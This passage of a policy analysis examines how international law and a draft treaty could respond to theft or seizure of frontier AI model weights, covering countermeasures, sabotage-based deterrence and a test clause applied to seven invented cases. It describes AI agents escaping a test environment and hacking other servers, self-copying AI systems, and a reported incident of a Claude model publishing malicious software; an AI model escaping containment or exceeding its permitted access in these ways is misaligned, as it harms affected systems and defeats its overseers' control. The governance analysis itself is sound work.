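| Technical help and warnings | The developer closes the breach, and likely victims repair their weaknesses | Consent of whoever receives the help |
| Denial of computing power and cloud services | The thief runs fewer copies and struggles to retrain them | Trade commitments |
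| Sanctions | The theft costs more, which may deter the next one | Trade commitments, and the immunity of state property |
| Countermeasures | Pressure to delete the copy, and sometimes the means to disable it | The target state must have broken international law first |
| Force | Destruction of the hardware at a known site | Self-defence against an armed attack, or authorisation by the UN Security Council |

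Notification requires the least agreement. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground for countries that regulate AI differently.

Warnings are more useful after the theft of a model than after most other thefts, because the developer still has the original. If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to search for them in the programs that run hospitals and power stations. The makers of those programs can then fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. This works however many copies exist, and even if nobody identifies the thief.

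Denying a thief computing power limits the scale of misuse. If each copy needs its own server with eight chips, a thief needs 80,000 chips to run ten thousand copies at once. That many chips are hard to smuggle or hide, but eight are not, and an embargo does not affect chips the thief already owns. Governments have wide freedom to stop chip sales. Trade agreements usually contain an exception for essential security interests, although a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether a government had grounds to invoke the exception.

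Sanctions cannot remove a copy either. Washington has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers for a decade, but they punish the hackers afterwards without protecting what was taken (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). Sanctions might deter a theft if the thief expected them. But the United States has not stated how it would respond to the theft of a model's weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The experts consulted for that paper ranked a national strategy to deter such attacks as the top priority in AI security. The paper recommends a detailed internal policy, mostly secret, and a shorter public statement that leaves the exact response open.

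If the culprit is a criminal gang or an AI system that copied itself, states can take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for the theft or knowingly shelters the copy. They can still sanction and arrest the gang's members. An AI system has no bank account in its own name to freeze, so the useful measures are finding its copies, cutting off their computing power and fixing weaknesses in the systems they might attack.

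### Whether copying weights breaks international law

The mildest measures are unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, which lawyers call *retorsion*. Governments may take them whether or not the theft broke international law. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's central bank reserves, and a government may take them only against a state that has already broken international law. The members can therefore go beyond retorsion only if the theft broke international law.

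No general treaty forbids espionage. Most states punish foreign spies under their own criminal law and send out spies themselves. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. Much then depends on whether entering a computer in another country breaches that country's sovereignty. Kurosaki, a Japanese international lawyer, sorts governments' positions into three camps, one of which contains two distinct views:

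| View | Held by | Is copying weights a breach of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a state is a breach | The African Union and France | Yes |
| Access is a breach only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions | The *Tallinn Manual* and most Western states | Usually not, because the original still works |
| Sovereignty has not yet become a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | No |
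| An operation may break international law "in certain circumstances" | The United States | Unclear |

Britain relies instead on the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but that rule covers only coercive acts. A thief who quietly copies a file does not force the victim's government to change any policy.

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest view. The African Union's position represents 55 states, and Austria extended the argument to industrial espionage in 2024. China and Russia invoke sovereignty too, though other governments often accuse them of breaching it. The International Court of Justice held in the *Nicaragua* case that a state that breaks a rule but denies or excuses its conduct tends to confirm the rule. On that reasoning, a government does not weaken the ban on hacking if it hacks a laboratory and then denies it.

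He may be right about the direction, but the states with the most capable intelligence services have not accepted the rule, for the obvious reason that a ban on all unauthorised access would cover their own operations. In 2015 hackers took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki argues that such tolerance is harder to justify for model weights, because stealing them gives the thief a capability rather than information about another state's capabilities.

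One existing commitment comes closer to covering AI theft. In September 2015, the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. The G20 governments adopted similar language that November. These are political commitments, not treaties, and an army that stole a model to plan cyberattacks could say it had no commercial purpose.

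Taking command of a system is easier to classify than copying it. A foreign service that locks an American developer out of its own model causes a loss of function, which is a breach of sovereignty under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach. A president who seizes a laboratory in his own country breaches no other state's sovereignty, so foreign governments could generally respond only with retorsion unless a treaty says otherwise.

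### Who may take countermeasures

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set conditions on countermeasures. An injured state may use them only to make the other state comply with the law, not to punish it. It must first call on the other state to comply and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It must stop once the other state has complied. After a theft of weights, compliance would mean deleting the copy and letting inspectors look for other copies.

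The most direct countermeasure would be a cyber operation to delete the copy. If the copy runs on the thief's own territory, the victim could justify the operation as a response to the theft, provided the theft was unlawful. If it runs on a rented server in a third country, that country may have done nothing wrong. The victim would then need the country's consent or a plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril that only the operation can avert. Kurosaki calls that plea narrow and contested. The possibility that somebody might misuse the model next year would probably not qualify.

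It is less clear whether other states may join in. If a foreign intelligence service steals an AI system from an American laboratory, it has taken nothing from Japan. In the *Nicaragua* case, the court said that acts short of an armed attack could justify proportionate countermeasures by the state that suffered them, but not by a third state. The Commission's articles let an uninjured state demand that a breach stop if the breached duty protects a collective interest of a group that includes that state. They mention only "lawful measures" if the breach continues, and do not settle whether these include countermeasures.

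Governments disagree about whether states uninjured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim. In 2019 Estonia's president said they could, while France's defence ministry rejected the idea. Outside cyberspace, states have moved somewhat towards acting on a victim's behalf. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and others froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although Russia had not attacked them. The freeze is a weak precedent for responding to the theft of an AI system, which may not breach international law. Few of those involved called the freeze a countermeasure, and it responded to a breach of the ban on aggression, which is a duty owed to every state.

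### When a cyber operation is an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council would probably not authorise force against the states most likely to steal an AI system, since Russia, China and the United States can all veto its resolutions. Using force against those states would therefore probably be lawful only if the theft counted as an armed attack.

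In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice distinguished the gravest uses of force from lesser ones by their "scale and effects". A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have counted as one rather than as a frontier incident, but a state that only supplies rebels with weapons does not. The court added that other states may defend the victim only if it declares that it has been attacked and asks for their help.

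Lawyers have applied the same test to cyber operations by comparing their effects with those of conventional weapons. An operation that killed people in a town by opening a dam would qualify as an armed attack. The first *Tallinn Manual* describes Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, as a use of force, but reports that its experts disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

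Copying a model injures nobody and breaks nothing, so it falls well below the threshold for an armed attack. France has said that considerable economic damage could also make a cyber operation an armed attack, but the developer still has its model, and losing a commercial lead doesn't fit well with a test based on violence. Taking command of a system and using it to shut down hospitals might meet the test if enough people died.

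If a thief uses the stolen model to attack a power grid and kills hundreds of people, the victim may defend itself against that attack, as it could if the attacker had written the software by hand. Force is much harder to justify before the attack. The traditional standard, from a dispute over the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time for deliberation. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

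### What a treaty can change

A treaty could make the seizure of a covered system unlawful without settling the argument about sovereignty. States could keep their present views on espionage and still promise not to seize one another's most capable models. Such a promise should be easier for the United States to accept than a ban on all unauthorised access, though American agencies would have to stop trying to copy covered Chinese models.

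The treaty could also state that members owe this duty to one another collectively. Japan could then object in its own right to the robbery of an American laboratory. Under the 2001 articles, a breach injures every party if it radically changes the position of all of them, and the Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example. A member might argue that the theft of one model does not meet that test. The drafters could avoid this dispute by stating that a seizure causing serious impairment injures all members and entitles each of them to take countermeasures.

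Members can consent in advance to actions that would otherwise need a legal excuse. They could promise to admit inspectors and to shut down any seized copy on their territory, which would remove the problem of a copy running on a rented server in a third country. A host state could accept the same duty in case its own leaders seize a system, so other states would not have to rely on retorsion alone.

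None of this binds a state that does not join the treaty. If such a state stole an AI system, members could still use retorsion, such as ending chip sales, but their right to take countermeasures would depend on the unsettled law described above. A treaty also cannot give its members a general licence to use force, because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting agreements. The African Union's Constitutive Act is a precedent for advance consent to intervention. It allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, which are far graver than copying an AI system. The Union has never used that power.

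### Protective actions against superintelligence

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 allows the use of force. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks), which MIRI believes would probably lead to human extinction.

Under Article XI of the draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council that governs the agreement finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

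Article XII lets a member take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The member may sabotage the project through a cyber operation, seize chips or launch a military strike on the hardware, but the action must be "necessary and proportionate". The article describes Protective Actions as a last resort, and except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Annexation and regime change are ruled out. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

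MIRI justifies the use of force as self-defence, and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting before an attack. It cites Stuxnet, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. They are much weaker evidence that the law allows it, since no government openly claimed responsibility for Stuxnet and many governments condemned the 2025 strikes as unlawful. MIRI's legal argument depends on its claim that building superintelligence would kill everyone. If that is true, waiting for an attack would make no sense.

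If theft were the trigger instead, most of this reasoning would not apply. The stolen model already exists, and its developer has presumably been running it for months without causing human extinction, so a claim of self-defence against that outcome would not be credible. The theft itself would not violate any of the articles that Article XII enforces, although the thief might violate one by training the model further.

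A strike on a server running a stolen copy would also achieve less than a strike on a large data centre, which can delay the training of a new model by months or years, because the duplicates would remain. MIRI's draft requires an action to stop when the threat no longer exists, but nobody could certify that for stolen weights. The draft's monitoring would also miss small sites, because it allows up to 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for the 1.05-terabyte model in the earlier example.

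A theft agreement should also change the order of decisions, requiring a finding before any severe measure. Article XII lets a member strike first and face review later, which is defensible if a delay could be fatal to everyone. After a theft, the main danger of acting early is hitting the wrong state, and a review would come too late to correct that. MIRI's requirements for a public statement of reasons and conditions for stopping would be worth keeping for every tier above a warning.

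### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states will sabotage one another's AI projects regardless of any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence, or let a rival lose control of it. Each would threaten to disable the other's project before either could happen, and the threat would discourage both from racing.

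*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalation ladder so that each side can tell how far the other has gone. The ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and physical attacks on the same targets to wider hostilities. The paper also proposes building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

Their example of covert sabotage includes "model weights stolen". Stealing weights may remove the advantage that a project was meant to give, even though it does not disable the project. A state that relied on this kind of deterrence would therefore want to keep the option of stealing weights, which a seizure agreement would prohibit. Barnett and Scher point out that laboratories' security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work.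 A seizure agreement would aim to keep both out.

The main criticism concerns escalation. Barnett and Scher rate this scenario's risk of war as high and its stability as ambiguous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that governments could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable and its consequences worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the standoff works only if the important governments already believe in it. It also expects the standoff to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what governments need to deter. It concedes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

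In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to a warning from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed escalation ladders, inspections and regular talks would reduce it. This is persuasive only if governments adopt those safeguards, because sabotage without inspections would leave most of the danger in place and add little stability.

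Critics also doubt that states would know whom to blame. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make confident attribution impossible, and an attacker who does not expect to be caught has less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal does not depend on attribution, because it works by disabling a dangerous project, not by retaliating for an attack.

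This reply is sound for a large training project, whose owner and location are usually known, but it does not address the risk that a victim will blame the wrong state. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. For the same reason, a government might mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival.

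After a theft, the victim must also decide who has the copy before choosing a target. In the earlier example, members who were fairly sure of each step were only about 63% sure that a particular government had ordered the theft. If states attacked whenever they were that confident, more than one attack in three would hit an innocent government.

Sabotage would be a weak deterrent to theft. Suppose that a stolen model is worth 60 units to the thief, that stealing it costs 5, and that the victim has an even chance of disabling every copy. The thief still expects to gain 25 units. If the members can identify the culprit half the time, they need a further penalty of more than 50 units to make the theft unattractive. Sanctions could be that large, while a strike on a server might only destroy some of the thief's hardware.

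Other critics question whether the nuclear comparison helps. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can deter too, and that states could clarify theirs through talks. Theft is a clearer line than progress towards superintelligence, since the weights have either been stolen or not, but it is also much easier to hide. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites the proposal as an example of the hype about military AI.

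An effective agreement against theft could make war slightly more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The agreement might need to offer these countries something in return, such as supervised access to the models.

### Wording the response

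The following wording sets out what the members owe one another and what they may do.

Every member owes all the others a duty not to commit or order a seizure, and not to knowingly let a seized copy run on its territory. A breach that causes serious impairment injures every member. After a warning, members search for the copy and help likely victims protect themselves. Once measures against a suspected copy start, members stop supplying chips and computing services to whoever runs it. If the copy is running on a member's territory, that member must shut it down and let inspectors confirm the shutdown. Once the council approves measures against a state, each member must take at least one measure of its choice from an agreed list, and may suspend obligations it owes that state. These measures must be proportionate, must spare medical and humanitarian supplies, and must end when the serious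 impairment ends. A member may not answer one seizure with another. Nothing in this agreement permits the use of force, which the United Nations Charter governs.

The first two sentences make the theft unlawful between members and allow a state that was not injured to respond in its own right. The word *knowingly* protects a government that has not yet learned of the copy.

The requirement to take *at least one measure of its choice* is modelled on Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which lets each member decide what action to take. A small country that depends on the offending state for gas could refuse visas to the officials responsible and leave financial sanctions to others. The listed measures need a minimum level of severity, because cautious governments would otherwise choose to send only a letter of protest.

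The phrase *may suspend obligations* permits countermeasures, and the sentence after it sets their most important limits. Because the measures end when the impairment ends, a state can have them lifted by deleting its copies and admitting inspectors. If it knew the sanctions would continue regardless, it would have little reason to cooperate.

The ban on answering one seizure with another rules out stealing the thief's best model in return, which would put a second dangerous copy into circulation. The ban still allows the developer to delete or disable its stolen weights, since the developer remains their legitimate controller. An operation on a foreign server, however, would need consent or have to qualify as a lawful countermeasure.

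Some governments would consider an agreement that does not authorise force too weak. If a terrorist group were days away from using a stolen model to release a pathogen, these governments would not want to rely on an embargo. The clause leaves them whatever rights they already have. They could help the local government raid the group's building, or claim self-defence if the attack were imminent and that government would not act. Explicit permission to use force would add little here, and a member could use it as a pretext for force in many other cases.

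## Testing a complete draft clause on seven cases

The clause below combines and shortens the earlier drafts. It is an illustration, and no government, company or international body has proposed it.

> 1. A covered system is an AI model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, or that has a listed dangerous ability. Versions saved during training count.
> 2. A seizure occurs when a person, a state or an AI system, without valid authority, obtains or passes on a covered system's weights, takes command of the system, or prevents its legitimate controller from changing or stopping it. Obtaining only a system's answers, training another model on them, or downloading weights that the controller has published is not a seizure.
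> 3. The legitimate controller is whoever the host state has entered in the register, acting by the registered procedure. An official order to stop or limit a system is not a seizure unless it reserves the system for those who gave the order.
> 4. A seizure causes serious impairment if it leaves a working copy that has a listed dangerous ability, and the controller cannot stop that copy within 72 hours of discovering the seizure. Copying alone does not cause serious impairment if anyone can lawfully download an equally dangerous model.
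> 5. If there is one credible indication of an actual, attempted or threatened seizure, members warn one another and help the developer.
> 6. If there are two independent indications of a seizure and the director declares serious impairment, members begin denying computing power to the copy after 48 hours, unless two thirds of the council object.
> 7. If there is also clear and convincing evidence that a state ordered the seizure or knowingly lets the copy run, two thirds of the council may approve sanctions and countermeasures against that state. The accused state has no vote. Nothing in this clause permits force.

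The clause has three response tiers: a warning, action against the copy and action against a state. Suppose that the agreement has twelve members, including every state in these seven invented cases:

- *Foreign service.* An intelligence service copies a model with the highest rating for cyberattacks. The developer's access logs and its internet provider's records both show the transfer, but the members are only about 63% sure which government ordered it.
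- *Disloyal employee.* An employee disappears with a copy of a model two generations old, which has none of the listed abilities.
- *Borrowed account.* Outsiders use a restricted model through a contractor's login.
- *Lawful suspension.* A government orders a developer to switch a model off, under a statute that lets a court review the order.
- *Defied court.* A head of government wants command of a laboratory's models, which have a listed ability. The register requires a court's consent and the court refuses. He sends officials to take the passwords anyway.
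- *Escaped agents.* AI agents leave a test environment and break into another company's servers. The weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer stops the agents on the fourth day, a few hours after noticing them.
- *Distillation.* A rival company trains its own model on millions of answers from a leading one.

| Case | Covered system? | Act | Valid authority? | Serious impairment? | Proof | Who decides | Result |
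|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service | Yes | Copying weights | No | Yes | Two indications of copying, too little against any state | Director, unless eight of eleven voting members object | Action against the copy |
| Disloyal employee | Yes, by computation | Copying weights | No | No | Enough for a warning | Director finds no serious impairment | Warning |
| Borrowed account | Yes | None, only answers | No | Does not arise | Not needed | Nobody | None |
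| Lawful suspension | Yes | None, the model is off | Yes | Does not arise | Not needed | Nobody | None |
| Defied court | Yes | Taking command | No | Yes, after 72 hours | Clear, because he acted openly | Director, then eight of eleven votes for measures against the state | Action against the copy, and against the state if the council agrees |
| Escaped agents | Yes | At least a credible threat | No | No | The developer's records | Nobody | Warning |
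| Distillation | Yes | None, only answers | Disputed | Does not arise | Not needed | Nobody | None |

### Where reasonable readers would differ

Few readers would object to action against the foreign service's copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage leading companies to release their models safely. Readers would be more likely to disagree about how the draft treats the state. At 63%, the evidence falls well short of clear and convincing, so the government that probably ordered the theft faces no penalty. A service that expects investigators to get no further has little to fear from the advance commitments to sanctions that Gekker and colleagues recommend. The draft accepts weaker deterrence to avoid punishing an innocent government. Deterrence is stronger if the members find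 the data centre, because they can then notify its government and act against that government if it leaves the copy running.

The employee's case depends on what "outdated" means. A model can be old and still be the best available at one dangerous task. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software from scratch. The director should therefore run the tests before deciding that a missing model is harmless.

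The borrowed-account case resembles a real event. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private online group used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used it to build simple websites. Some governments would want at least a warning of such a breach, because a criminal group could get in the same way.

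Under the draft they get none automatically, because the developer can close the account by itself, though any member may still call a meeting. The case also exposed a fault in the earlier definition of seizure, which excluded "a customer's ordinary access" but not a contractor's. The complete clause therefore defines seizure by what the outsiders obtained. If the contractor's login had let them download the weights or rewrite the model's instructions, it would have been a seizure.

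A lawful suspension becomes harder to classify if the government keeps using the model. Suppose it orders the developer to cut off everyone except its security agency, which wants to check whether a fault has been fixed. The order reserves the system for the government that issued it, which is a seizure if the clause is read literally. Most readers would accept this for a week of testing but not for a year of intelligence work. A drafter could allow official testing for a fixed period, provided that the developer's staff run the tests and the government notifies the other members.

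Defying the court looks like the clearest breach, but the head of government may argue that the judges exceeded their powers or that an emergency left no time to persuade them. The members need not settle either point, since his government wrote the register entry that required the court's consent. If the same judges consent a week later, his command becomes valid and the measures should stop. If he has replaced the judges in the meantime, the members must decide whether the new judges' consent counts, a question the register was supposed to spare them. The draft's only good answer is a rule that consent must come from the judges who were in office when the case began.

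Action against the copy might also achieve little here, because the government may already have all the chips it needs.

With the escaped agents, readers could disagree about whether anyone took command. The developer was able to stop the agents as soon as it noticed them, which suggests that it never lost control, but they had been directing themselves for four days. The members don't need to settle this, because agents that break out and attack other computers are at least a credible threat to copy themselves. Some would also object that counting the 72 hours from discovery favours developers that are slow to notice. Counting from the escape would make the impairment serious if the model had a listed ability, but the director would be declaring it after the agents had stopped, when there was nothing left to act against.

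A warning would still be useful, since other organisations may need to clean up affected systems. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a malicious software package published by a Claude model reached 15 real systems. California's law would probably not even require anyone to report such events. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, finds that nearly all appear to fall outside the state's definition, though it leaves the question to a proper legal analysis.

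Governments disagree most about distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accepts that distillation is generally legitimate but calls these campaigns malicious and says the Chinese government was likely aware of them. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

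The United States can respond without a trigger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay the Chinese developer Z.AI's next flagship model. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely. These figures come from anonymous sources, but they suggest that one large supplier of chips can have a substantial effect on its own.

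### Changing one element at a time

| Change to the clause | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| An event counts only after death or injury | The foreign service, the employee, the defied court and the escaped agents lead to no duty at all |
| Every member must approve anything beyond a warning | The foreign service and the defied court lead only to a warning |
| Computation alone decides how serious a loss is | The employee's old model leads to action against the copy |
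| Any unauthorised use is a seizure | The borrowed account leads to a warning |
| Every tier requires clear and convincing evidence | The foreign service's theft leads to nothing, not even a warning |
| The host state's law decides who has authority | None at first, but the defied court's case becomes lawful if new judges approve the takeover |
| Distillation is a seizure | The rival's training leads to a warning, and to much more if its model has a listed ability |

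Requiring physical harm weakens the clause most, because it excludes every case in which the members could have done something useful. Requiring unanimity affects fewer cases, but they are the two gravest. Removing the accused state's vote would restore the verdicts in those two cases only if none of its allies objected. Under MIRI's draft treaty, even inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

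If every tier required a high standard of proof, the members would have to keep quiet about a theft they were about 87% sure had happened. On the earlier figures, two independent indications would make them that sure, which is just short of "clear and convincing".

Adding distillation means removing only a few words from the definition, but it has the largest consequences because it could turn a dispute over terms of service into a confrontation between governments. Suppose that the rival's model can break into well-defended systems, which no open model can. The original developer cannot stop it, so the impairment is serious, and the members would have to cut off computing power to a major company's own product. If the company's government knew about the distillation, as the American agencies think likely in China's case, the council could then approve sanctions for knowingly letting a seized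 copy run.

### Too many alarms, or none

Members soon stop paying attention to a clause that minor events can trigger. The signs would be a long run of false warnings and governments taking longer to answer each one. On the earlier figures, warnings are worth sending if at least one in eleven proves right. If the actual proportion stayed below that for a year, the council would have good reason to narrow the clause.

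Most reports that don't warrant an international response would involve stolen access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that Symantec's researchers set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly scans for models and attempts to use stolen keys. One group sent it instructions for an agent that would steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, running for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. These are crimes, and occasionally serious ones, but a council of governments could not meet about them.

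The computation threshold could also cover too much. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reached partially created models in some cases. Suppose a customer had started with an open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added a few hours of training. The draft counts the total, so the theft of this slightly modified public model would trigger warnings between governments. Excluding the operations that produced published weights would fix this, and the list would still cover a modified model with a dangerous ability.

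Some false alarms would be deliberate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could abuse incident reporting systems to distract regulators from real incidents. A thief might send the director fifty plausible reports on the night of the theft. Registered developers should therefore have a separate, authenticated channel, which inspectors check before anonymous tips.

A clause that never takes effect is harder to diagnose, because there may have been no thefts to trigger it. But intruders do get into leading AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

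*Deviant Machines* gives several reasons to distrust a record that shows few or no incidents. In the training runs behind two of the incidents it studied, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples. Using public traces, the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known activity by stray agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The company that runs an agent usually controls the records and decides when to publish them. The paper proposes that companies count the cases they contained as well as their failures. Developers covered by the clause could similarly report each year how many suspicious transfers they had examined and how many were attempted thefts. A leading laboratory that found no attempts in two years would probably not be looking hard enough.

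The members could find out whether the procedure works before a real theft by staging the theft of a dummy file. This would test every step, from the staff noticing the theft to the director's decision. The deadlines in the drafts allow eight days from the first suspicion to action against a copy. If a rehearsal took a month, the members would know which step had caused the delay. They should also practise difficult cases, such as a government that refuses to admit inspectors or two members that contradict each other about the logs.

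Exercises can also cause false alarms. In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their readiness. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. Every member government should know in advance which week a theft exercise will take place, but the staff who monitor the alarms should not.

### Pretexts and frightened victims

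A government could accuse a rival of seizure to damage the rival's AI industry. It might refuse to show inspectors its evidence, start its own measures before the director had decided, or find new reasons to continue them after the copy was gone. None of these actions proves bad faith, since a real victim may also be impatient and secretive about its sources, but a government that did all three would deserve suspicion.

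The voting rules and the ban on force limit what such a government could gain, and a review afterwards would also give it something to lose. MIRI's draft lets members lodge a complaint about the misuse of force or sabotage against AI projects, as they can about any other violation. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Reviewers who took no part in the original decision would be more credible, and they should publish their report even if it embarrasses the director. If the members have cut off an innocent company's computing power, they should compensate the company. Making the accuser pay would discourage honest accusations too, so the accuser should pay only if it fabricated evidence.

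Victims may also decide that reporting is not worth the trouble. Signs of this would be that members keep learning of thefts from journalists or one another's intelligence services, or that reports stop after one developer suffers for making one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how fear of liability leads companies to suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different.

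Secrecy adds to the problem because, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), worries about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. The paper contrasts this with European aviation, where Regulation 376/2014 requires reports of safety incidents but also removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment. Pilots and regulators also share an interest in preventing crashes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems may work better where those who report share an interest in preventing the harm, or where the law gives them a safe harbour (protection from penalties if they report). A laboratory that has lost its best model wants to regain control of it, but reporting the loss could drive customers away, so it would need the safe harbour.

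That protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. If a developer left its weights on an open server, its customers should be able to sue it using other evidence, but not the report it made to the inspectors. If the protection also covered the conduct, a careless developer could escape liability by reporting promptly. Inspectors could keep the developer's name confidential for the first few days, as long as they told likely victims what to guard against.

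A laboratory under the control of a defiant head of government cannot report anything he forbids, so the members would depend on individual engineers to report a seizure. MIRI's draft has the most detailed protection for such people. It bans retaliation, overrides confidentiality agreements, allows anonymous reports, and offers asylum to them and their families. A seizure agreement could adopt this almost unchanged. Few governments would want to promise asylum to one another's engineers, but without some such promise the clause would rely on engineers to report at great personal risk.

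### Expiry, review and exit

Measures under the clause should end automatically, because governments are often slow to lift sanctions that no longer serve a purpose. Expiry matters most for action against a copy, which can begin without any vote in its favour. With a 30-day limit, such action could continue only if the council approved it. The disadvantage is that stolen weights remain usable, so a thief could wait for the members to lose interest. Renewal should therefore not require unanimity. The European Union has had to renew its economic sanctions on Russia unanimously every six months, and Hungary has used the deadlines to bargain.

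In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer end. None of them sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose. For an agreement that limits the computing power used in training, he recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

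The agreement should have no end date. A fixed term suits limits on training, which become a greater burden over time if AI turns out to be safe. A ban on stealing models places very little burden on honest members, and there is no obvious date on which theft should become acceptable. Finke warns that developers could use the time before an expiry date to prepare a burst of activity. Intelligence services could similarly get into a laboratory's network and wait for the ban to end.

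The technical parts will go out of date much faster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the computation thresholds in earlier proposals were meant to be revised periodically, and that one proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise them. MIRI's draft lets its director change certain limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same power would suit the list of dangerous abilities, because a new model could make the list obsolete between meetings. MIRI's draft also provides for a conference every three years to review the whole agreement.

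States will want to know how they can leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that exit clauses encourage states to join by insuring each against others leaving or circumstances changing. A long notice period also makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely. But Finke recommends only four months' notice, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements he compares it with, because somebody has built a frontier data centre in about four months, and members may need to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider who starts building one.

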